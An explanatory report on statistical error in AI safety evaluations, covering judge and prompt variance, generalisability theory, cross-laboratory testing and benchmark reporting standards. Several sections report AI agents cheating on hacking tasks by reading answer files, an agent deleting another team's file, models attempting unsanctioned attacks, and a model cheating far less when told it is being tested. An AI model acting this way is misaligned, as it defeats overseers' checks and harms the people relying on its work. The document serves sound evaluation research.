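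The same method would work for judge prompts. Suppose three prompts define a paraphrase of a copyrighted text as harmless and give harmful rates of 13%, 15% and 17%, while three others define it as harmful and give 33%, 35% and 37%. Together, the six rates average 25% and span 24 points. The variance is only 2.7 within each group and 100 between the groups, so about 97% of the spread comes from the differing definitions of harm. Reporting 15% under one definition and 35% under the other is more informative than reporting an average of 25% and calling it unstable.

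### Projecting the error of a new design

Generalisability theory, a method from educational testing, uses a small experiment to predict the error of larger ones. The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies it to AI benchmarks. The small experiment, called a G-study, estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. A D-study then uses these variance components to predict the error of untried designs.

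In the simplest case, M judges each grade the same N items. Each grade is the overall mean plus an effect of the item, an effect of the judge and an effect of that judge on that item. The variance of the average grade is then:

Var = item/N + judge/M + (item by judge)/(NM)

The judge term is divided only by M because all of one judge's grades share that judge's strictness. More items don't reduce it. If the item variance is 0.20, the judge variance is 0.01 and there is no interaction, the standard errors are:

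| Items | Judges | Grades | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.102 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 0.101 |
| 400 | 4 | 1,600 | 0.055 |

Quadrupling the items to 1,600 hardly changes the error, but keeping 400 items and adding three judges, which also takes 1,600 grades, almost halves it. A researcher with 1,600 items and one judge who ignored the judge variance would calculate an error of √(0.20/1,600), or 0.011, a ninth of the true value. An item-by-judge variance of 0.05 would be five times the judge variance, but it would change the error in each design by less than 0.001 because the formula divides it by both N and M.

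The formula treats the judges as a random sample from all suitable judges. A laboratory that only wants to know how one particular judge would grade more items can drop the judge term, but its result then applies only to that judge.

When a G-study has few judges, its estimates of the variance components are uncertain. With three judges whose effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the judge variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. Gringras's study had only six models and four benchmarks, so its generalisability coefficient was also uncertain. This coefficient is the share of variance in models' combined scores that reflects stable differences between models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score could be useless or very reliable.

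### Fixed questions or all similar questions

A standard error also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

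Suppose a model answers 200 questions R times each. The variance between questions is 0.09, and the variance between repeated answers to one question is 0.05:

benchmark accuracy: Var = 0.05/(200R)

generalised accuracy: Var = 0.09/200 + 0.05/(200R)

Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the standard error of benchmark accuracy from 1.6 to 0.5 percentage points, but reduces that of generalised accuracy only from 2.6 to 2.2. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, says this happened for some pairs of the 22 models tested.

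Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models for estimating generalised accuracy. A basic one sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this approach gave estimates similar to a simple average but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, which researchers can partly check.

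The method also showed differences between tasks with similar average scores. Models scored about 83% both on reading tables about penguins and on judging logical arguments. On the penguin task, they answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Repeating each question more times would therefore help more on the logic task, while adding questions would help more on the penguin task.

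### Where the error in a safety benchmark comes from

The three benchmarks in the NIST study have answer keys, so judges add no variance. Messing's total evaluation error framework also covers judges, prompts, temperature and their interactions. Its main safety example is AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, the industry consortium that funded the work.

Messing collected responses from four models to 36 AILuminate requests in 12 hazard categories, then dropped three refusals, leaving 141 items. Three judge models each graded every item eight times with every combination of five prompts and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 grades. The experiment cost about $12.

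| Source | Share of the variance in the average score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item | 20.8% |
| Item by judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt by judge | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording | Under 0.5% |

Three of these terms, which together make up 73% of the variance, shrink when a researcher adds judges. Doubling the judges from three to six would remove about half of that, or 36% of the total variance. Doubling the items would remove about 19% of the total.

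In Messing's April 2026 version, the item-by-judge interaction was instead the largest source of variance, at 43.9%. The results differ partly because that version reported shares of the variance among single grades, not of the average, and averaging divides the interaction term by 141 × 3 = 423 but the judge term only by 3. The estimates must also have changed, because the April version projected the largest gain from doubling the items. Such a change is not surprising with only three judges. The item-by-judge share also depends heavily on the scale, rising from 44% to 87% when measured in log-odds. The finding that judges matter much more than prompt wording is more reliable than any of the exact percentages.

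Messing then projected the error of 360 designs. In the usual design, one judge grades each item once, using one prompt. Using three judges and three prompts costs nine times as much and lowers the standard error by 49%. The largest design, with three judges, five prompts and eight repeats, costs 120 times as much as the usual one but lowers the error by only a few per cent more. Repeats add little because they reduce only the random noise from rerunning a judge with the same settings. Messing also found that a small pilot led to the same broad advice as a run 4.5 times its size, so researchers can look for the main source of error before they spend most of the budget.

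### Why prompt wording looks negligible in one study and large in another

Messing attributes under 0.5% of the variance to prompt wording, which is compatible with Zhang's finding that one model's harmful rate changed by 24.2 points across 12 judge prompts.

Zhang used one judge, so the results can't separate a new prompt's general effect on judges from its particular effect on that judge. Messing separates the two, and the prompt-by-judge interaction is at least 25 times as large as the main effect of wording. Rewording a prompt seems to make some judges stricter and others more lenient, and these shifts mostly cancel in an average over judges but can't cancel in a study with only one.

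The items also differ. About 94% of Messing's items were safe, and the judges agreed unanimously on most of them, so few grades were likely to change under a new prompt. Zhang's items included the copyright requests that caused much of the instability. Zhang's prompts varied in structure as well as wording.

Finally, Zhang reports the range (maximum minus minimum) for the most sensitive of six models. The average range was 13.4 points. A range also tends to grow as a researcher tries more prompts, whereas a variance share depends on what else varies. For example, DeepSeek V3's published rates have a range of 24 points across 12 prompts. If each grade counts as 0 or 1, differences between the prompts account for only about 4% of the variance among single grades. They account for about 94% of the variance among averages that each cover 400 requests graded with one prompt, because averaging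 removes most of the other variation.

A laboratory that uses one judge should therefore test several prompts, even though Messing found only a tiny main effect of wording. Adding judges would reduce both the judge variance and the prompt-by-judge variance.

### Does averaging bring scores closer to the truth?

A smaller standard error doesn't make a score more valid, so Messing also compared designs against known answers. He simulated three strategies on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, using the same number of calls for each. The first ran each question three times with one prompt, the second ran more questions once each, and the third used the mix of questions, prompts and repeats with the lowest projected error. The third strategy halved the typical error of standard single-prompt testing. In the April version, the third strategy's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98%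 of the time, compared with 91–93% for the other two.

Most of the advantage appeared after the simulation had used all 200 available questions, when only a design with several prompts could still improve. The halving therefore applies to benchmarks with a limited supply of questions. When new questions are available, adding those first is better according to Messing's projections.

Human judgments give a more direct test. In an audit of propaganda, nine people labelled which country each of 50 responses favoured. Single configurations of judge, prompt and temperature agreed with the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, with a range of 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80%, which beat 73% of the single configurations. Averaging protects a researcher from a poor choice. The best single configuration still did better, but a researcher could not identify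 it without human labels.

The benefit of averaging also depends on the scoring method. One test used 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated on a five-point scale, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner.

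### Noise that developers can exploit

Unmeasured variance also lets a developer improve a score without improving the model. Before the release of Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Suppose a developer submits K equally good variants. The best score will exceed their true quality by:

expected inflation = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

Each Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For K = 27, the expected maximum of the Z values is about 2, so the inflation is about 2σ.

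Messing estimated this inflation in Elo points, the site's rating scale, for 27 variants. The table gives the result for the sample of matches and a projection to the 3,464 votes that a typical model had received at launch:

| How the winner is chosen | In the sample | At 3,464 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges and five prompts, averaged | 32 | 7 |

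More votes greatly reduce the inflation under human voting and under the averaged design, but not with a single judge and prompt. The 41-point figure depends on the assumption that the developer can benefit from a different judge and prompt for each variant. A leaderboard that fixes both in advance would remove much of this opportunity, although developers could still tune a model to score well with that judge.

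### Designs for comparing two models

The average score of one model and the difference between two models need different designs. If a judge is equally strict with both models, the strictness cancels when a researcher subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the model-by-judge interaction, or how much more a judge favours one model than other judges do. With M judges who grade both models, and leaving out the items, the variance of the difference is:

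Var(difference) = 2 × (model by judge)/M

In the earlier example, a judge variance of 0.01 gave a single-judge score an error of about 10 points. If the model-by-judge variance is 0.0004, the error in the difference between two models is only √0.0008, or 2.8 points. This fits Zhang's finding that the order of models was steadier than their rates. It also means a large judge share like AILuminate's doesn't show that rankings are unreliable. Messing acknowledges that the framework doesn't yet estimate the interaction between the tested model and the judge, the component a ranking depends on most.

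Messing estimated the interaction between models and scaffolds using 17 models that had run Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six scaffolds, and found a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing added the variation between tasks and the interaction between models and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

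To estimate this kind of interaction, researchers have to run each of the study's models with each of its judges or scaffolds. If each model runs only in its developer's preferred scaffold, the effects of model and scaffold are completely aliased, and no later analysis can separate them.

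## Reporting standards and comparisons between laboratories

Most public safety scores are hard to compare between laboratories because each developer tests its own models in its own setup. Developers publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. When scores in two developers' system cards differ, the difference could come from the models, the setups, or both. A full description of each setup would help readers judge how much of the difference comes from the setups. Developers can also test each other's models or leave the testing to one outside group.

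### What a reader needs to reproduce a score

To repeat a test, another researcher needs to know the setting of every option that could change the score. The table lists the main options and what OpenAI (2025) disclosed about them for a test of two Anthropic models. The test, StrongREJECT v2, measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it produce forbidden content.

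| Setting | What to record | OpenAI's StrongREJECT test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date and type of access | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, through the public API |
| Safeguards | Which filters outside the model were on | Some relaxed for the test |
| Reasoning | On or off, and the token limit | On in most cases |
| Items | Source, number and selection | 60 questions from areas that OpenAI's policies prohibit |
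| Attempts | Number per item and how they differ | About 20 variations of each question |
| Grader | Model, prompt and error rate against human labels | An automated grader, with examples of its errors |
| Score | Exact formula | Average over the most harmful tenth of attempts |

OpenAI's account includes enough detail to understand the test but not to rerun it, because it doesn't name the grader model or print its prompt. In Zhang's HarmBench study, changing the judge prompt alone could nearly triple a model's measured rate of harmful responses.

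Whether a model's safeguards are on or off during a test changes what its score means. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attempted forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute simulated every scenario and turned off the classifiers that normally block GPT-6 Astra's cyberattacks. The result therefore describes what the model tries to do, and a customer using it with the classifiers on might see far fewer attacks.

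System cards also leave gaps. Gringras notes that their benchmarks send questions directly to the model, so the scores may not hold inside a scaffold. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) notes that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on the hacking benchmark Cybench without an audit of how the model had passed, which leaves open whether it cheated.

Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited every attempt. With ordinary instructions, the models passed in 41.5% of attempts, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test's own files. The models therefore passed without cheating in 26.1% of attempts.

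Earlier audits had found much less cheating. NIST found it in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of all logs and the second is a share of successes. Developers who report a pass rate for hacking tasks in a system card should state whether the model had internet access, whether anyone checked for cheating, and what counted as cheating.

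### Two laboratories test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It warned that the comparison was not exact, because it knew its own models better and had different access to Anthropic's. It also cautioned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions.

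Several settings did not carry over from one company's models to the other's. OpenAI and Anthropic structure system and developer messages differently, so OpenAI left out its tests of developer messages. In at least one remaining test, the prompt's marker for the boundary of the user's text didn't quite match Claude's format.

The test of conflicts between system and user instructions had a larger problem, which was that OpenAI replayed the same user messages to every model. People had written those messages while probing particular OpenAI models for weaknesses, so the messages couldn't be adapted to a new model's replies and targeted weaknesses it may not have. Both Claude models did better than o3 on this test. OpenAI acknowledged that this was expected, since the attacks were aimed at its own models, but noted that Claude had also done well on related tests.

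On one test of whether a model keeps a password secret, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000, so the test could not separate them. On the hallucination tests, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.

Which developer looks better on hallucination depends on the formula for the hallucination rate. Suppose model A refuses 70 of 100 questions, answers 10 correctly and gets 20 wrong, while model B refuses 10, answers 40 correctly and gets 50 wrong. Model A gives fewer false answers per 100 questions (20 against 50), but a larger share of its answers are false (67% against 56%).

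The effect of reasoning also depended on the model and the test. OpenAI's reasoning models were generally among the strongest, but Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with reasoning on. The Claude models also did better without reasoning in one jailbreak test. Even if every model were tested with reasoning on, the setting wouldn't affect them all equally.

The exercise was not designed to have both laboratories run the same test on the same models, so it can't show how much a score depends on who runs it. That would take four scores. In an invented example, o3 scores 90 and Opus 4 scores 80 in OpenAI's setup, while o3 scores 84 and Opus 4 scores 86 in Anthropic's:

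home advantage = (90 − 80) − (84 − 86) = 12

Each model leads in its own developer's setup, and the 12-point interaction is larger than the 4-point difference between the models' averages (87 and 83). Two laboratories could run such a check on a single benchmark while sharing only access to their models.

OpenAI concluded that more standard evaluation software would make future exercises easier, and saw a role for government testers such as the US and British institutes. Government institutes have also run joint tests, including the agent exercise that examined Cybench token limits. That exercise aimed more to improve testing methods than to rank models. Joint tests between companies may stay rare. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic as expecting closely coordinated work to be a small part of its safety evaluations.

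### How the grader widened a gap

The two Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini on StrongREJECT. After checking many of the apparent failures by hand, OpenAI concluded that grader errors caused most of that gap. The grader made mistakes on every model, but more often on Claude.

In one example, a landlord who despised families and disabled people asked for a professional way to turn them away. Sonnet 4 refused outright, and the grader counted this as a success. Opus 4 ignored the request and listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, that apply equally to all applicants. The grader counted this as a failure, although the answer didn't help the landlord discriminate.

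OpenAI's choice of metric probably made these errors more important. Its score, Goodness@0.1, averages only the tenth of attempts with the most harmful responses. If the grader's own scores determine which attempts those are, its false alarms will be concentrated among them. With 60 questions and 20 variations, a model faces 1,200 attempts, and 120 of them count. For a model that resists every attack, false alarms would have this effect:

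| False alarms | Average over all attempts | Goodness@0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (12 attempts) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 5% (60 attempts) | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Two equally safe models could therefore differ by 0.40 because the grader is slightly more accurate on one model's style of refusal. The metric is still useful, since an attacker needs only the attacks that work, but it requires a much more accurate grader than a plain average does.

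Checking failures by hand corrects only some of the grader's errors. If OpenAI's reviewers mainly read responses that the grader had marked as harmful, they would have missed harmful responses that it had passed. Reviewing a random sample of both marked and passed responses would give the grader's error rate for each model.

### One tester for every model

A single outside tester can give every model the same items, grader and scoring rule. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and keep the items private to keep them out of training data.

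One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, a news report, gives some details of the design. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. These are some of the results:

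| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences between laboratories' setups can't explain these gaps, which is an advantage over comparing system cards. Small gaps are still uncertain. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the better models is unclear, but it is plainly far from the bottom two.

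The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model could score 4% by always cheating in one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in many. According to Faisal, Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, which would help readers tell these patterns apart.

Percentages from different benchmarks in the tracker can measure different things. The chemical-weapons benchmark reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵, or 19% and 59% respectively. Faisal reports that attacks hidden in web pages or files succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases, apparently with 15 attempts allowed. Under the same assumption, the rate for one attempt would be about 17%.

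Gray Swan's tracker lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Gemini 4 Neon, so averaging all of each model's results would compare the two models on different tests.

### The same two models in another test

A single tester removes differences between laboratories, but the results still depend on the setup that the tester chose. Goodhart Labs, another testing group, has its own benchmark for cheating, which is still in development. The results come from peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by one of the group's researchers:

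| Tester | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Goodhart Labs | About 10% | About 30% |

The models tie in one test, while in the other Opus cheats about three times as often. Each result can be right for the scenarios it tested. Fable 5.2 cheated close to 0% of the time in nearly all of Goodhart Labs' environments, and two environments accounted for most of its 10% cheating rate. Without those two, it would have looked almost perfectly honest.

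The same post describes a test of whether models behave differently when they know that someone is testing them. In an environment built to tempt agents into cheating, the prompt either did or didn't begin with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 |
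| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 |

The interaction is −27 − (−4) = −23 points. A tester would find a huge improvement from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 if the prompts made the test's purpose obvious, and a smaller one if they disguised it. The evidence covers one environment and a few days of work, and the post calls its findings very tentative, but they are still a reason for testers to vary how much a test looks like a test.

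Instructions not to cheat also have uneven effects. In the Dreadnode study, the strictest warning lowered the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but Kouremetis reports that warnings increased cheating in four models. The study's 1,518 attempts work out to one for each combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and three prompts, so one extra case of cheating would raise a model's rate for a given prompt by about 4 percentage points. Some of the four increases may therefore be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the fall in the average.

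### A checklist for autointerpretability scores

Reporting standards try to make scores comparable even when no single tester runs everything. For the scores that language models give to SAE latents, van der Ben and colleagues propose five items that every paper should report:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researcher chose them |
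| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | ICC, the overlap of the top latents, or both |

The list is short enough for researchers to use, but it omits some important options. It does not include the wording of descriptions, which was the largest source of variance in one of the study's tests. It also omits the scorer, whose effect van der Ben and colleagues did not study. Even when a paper reports the corpus and explainer, a large difference between results can remain unexplained, as it did between two of the study's runs on the same SAE.

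They also propose checking a metric's stability before interpreting a difference between SAEs. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times while changing one option, usually the random draw of examples. As a minimum condition for a reliable comparison, the metric's ICC must be at least 0.5 and the overlap of the top latents must be at least twice what chance would produce.

The overlap threshold is low. If two draws each select the best 10 of 250 latents, sharing a single latent gives an overlap of 1/19, or 0.053, which is 2.6 times the overlap expected by chance, and passes. Two random selections would share at least one latent, and so pass, about a third of the time. A researcher who plans to study the top ten latents individually needs a much higher threshold and should average the overlap over many pairs of draws.

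The ICC threshold, by contrast, may be too strict for a paper that averages several draws. If one draw has an ICC of r, the average of n draws has a reliability of:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Applied to the published ICCs, the formula gives the number of draws needed to reach 0.5:

| Metric and model | ICC of one draw | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, Pythia-160M | 0.349 | 2 |
| Detection, Pythia-160M | 0.178 | 5 |
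| Fuzzing, Apertus-8B | 0.162 | 6 |
| Detection, Apertus-8B | 0.071 | 14 |

Simulation and purity had ICCs below zero on both models, so the formula gives no useful number for them. For the other two metrics, a researcher can use it after a failed check to estimate how much more scoring to do, though more draws would not make fuzzing robust to changes in wording.

### Standards for circuits and benchmarks

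Méloux and colleagues likewise call for circuit studies to report stability routinely. A useful report would give the average overlap between circuits from resampled data, the size of each circuit, and how often the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Without the sizes and disagreement rates, readers can't interpret a low overlap.

For ordinary benchmarks, the OLMES standard covers options that papers often leave out. According to Gringras's summary, these include the prompt format, the context the model receives, the exact task definition and how researchers normalise the model's probabilities.

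Length normalisation can change which answer a model appears to choose. Some tests score each possible answer by the probability that the model assigns to its text. Suppose answer A has two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, and answer B has five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.04 for A and 0.031 for B, so A scores higher. Averaging per token gives B the higher score, 0.5 to 0.2. A standard that specifies which rule to use would remove this difference between papers, but wouldn't be evidence that the rule is better.

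Gringras also used pre-registration, which means publishing the planned tests and analyses before collecting the data. The plan listed 29 choices a researcher could make when analysing the results. Pre-registration also left a record of a mistake, which was that the items first chosen to measure sycophancy turned out to test factual recall. Gringras added a new sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the old items as a control.

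Another useful disclosure was that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, built most of the evaluation software. Gringras warns that this could favour Opus in ways that ordinary statistical checks would miss, and has released the code so that others can rebuild the test with a different model. Few checklists include the question of which AI system wrote the test, but it will matter more as models write more evaluation code.

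A reporting standard also needs to require laboratories to state whether an error bar describes accuracy on the given questions or on all similar questions. NIST distinguishes between the two, and the choice can change whether a difference is statistically significant.

Anthropic's recommended method for setting computing limits became common practice when Terminal-Bench adopted it. The method became part of the software that everyone runs, so users didn't have to remember to apply it. SAE libraries could likewise save the loading options, evaluation settings and stability results automatically with every score.

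### Cost, secrecy and tuning

Some of these checks are cheap, such as Messing's $12 comparison of judges, but new agent runs cost much more. According to peralice, the post on Fable 5.2 tested only one prompt change because of this cost. Requiring every agent to run in ten scaffolds would exclude many small research groups, so it makes sense to require more judge configurations than agent configurations.

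Confidentiality is a harder objection to answer. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to release it publicly, so outsiders can't check whether a developer's test uses the same settings as the framework. Publishing test questions about weapons could help attackers or let models memorise the answers. The token limit, number of attempts, grader and scoring formula are usually much less sensitive, and testers can often publish them while keeping the questions private. Some settings are themselves dangerous to publish, such as the wording of a jailbreak that still works.

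Even when test questions are private, a developer could tune a model to the test by learning from repeated scores which behaviour the grader rewards. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. If the private evaluations resemble the public ones, paying customers could have more chances to improve their public scores. The private sales are not evidence of bias, but readers would benefit from knowing how much the two kinds of evaluation overlap.

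A common standard can also spread a poor default. If every laboratory adopted a grader that marks lawful redirection as a failure, their scores would be comparable but would all favour blunt refusals, and developers might then train models to refuse more bluntly. A standard therefore needs a version number and regular checks against human labels. A tester who corrects the grader should also regrade saved responses so that old and new models stay comparable.

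### A fixed standard or a reported range

A fixed configuration is best for tracking one kind of behaviour across many models and over time, but it can't show whether the models would rank the same under another reasonable setup. Reporting each model's range of scores across reasonable setups does show this, but readers can easily misread the ranges.

In Zhang's study, for example, DeepSeek V3's harmful rates under the four judge prompts shown earlier ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranged from 4.8% to 21.8%. Sonnet's rate was lower under every prompt, by 8.5, 9.5, 12.2 and 15.7 points, so across these prompts only the size of its advantage is uncertain. Papers that compare models should report the range of these differences, because the models' separate ranges overlap and don't show that one model had the lower rate under every prompt.

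In the one environment tested, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 under both prompts, by 23 points without the added line and 46 points with it. The comparison between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is less certain because the two benchmarks gave different results. A fair report would say that Fable 5.2 cheated less than Opus 5.5 in Goodhart Labs' scenarios, by about 20 points, and that the two models tied in Gray Swan's benchmark.

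As in a multiverse analysis, the range of results also depends on which variations researchers include, so they should list and justify those variations before starting the runs.

Combining the two approaches takes fewer evaluations than testing every model in every configuration. Running 20 models in eight configurations takes 160 evaluations. A tester could instead run all 20 in one standard configuration, then run only the four models whose order matters most to a decision in the other seven. This takes 20 + 28 = 48 evaluations and still gives eight paired differences for each pair of those four models. The tester should also run a few of the remaining models, chosen at random, in the other seven configurations, because a model that looks safe in the standard configuration may have learned to recognise it.
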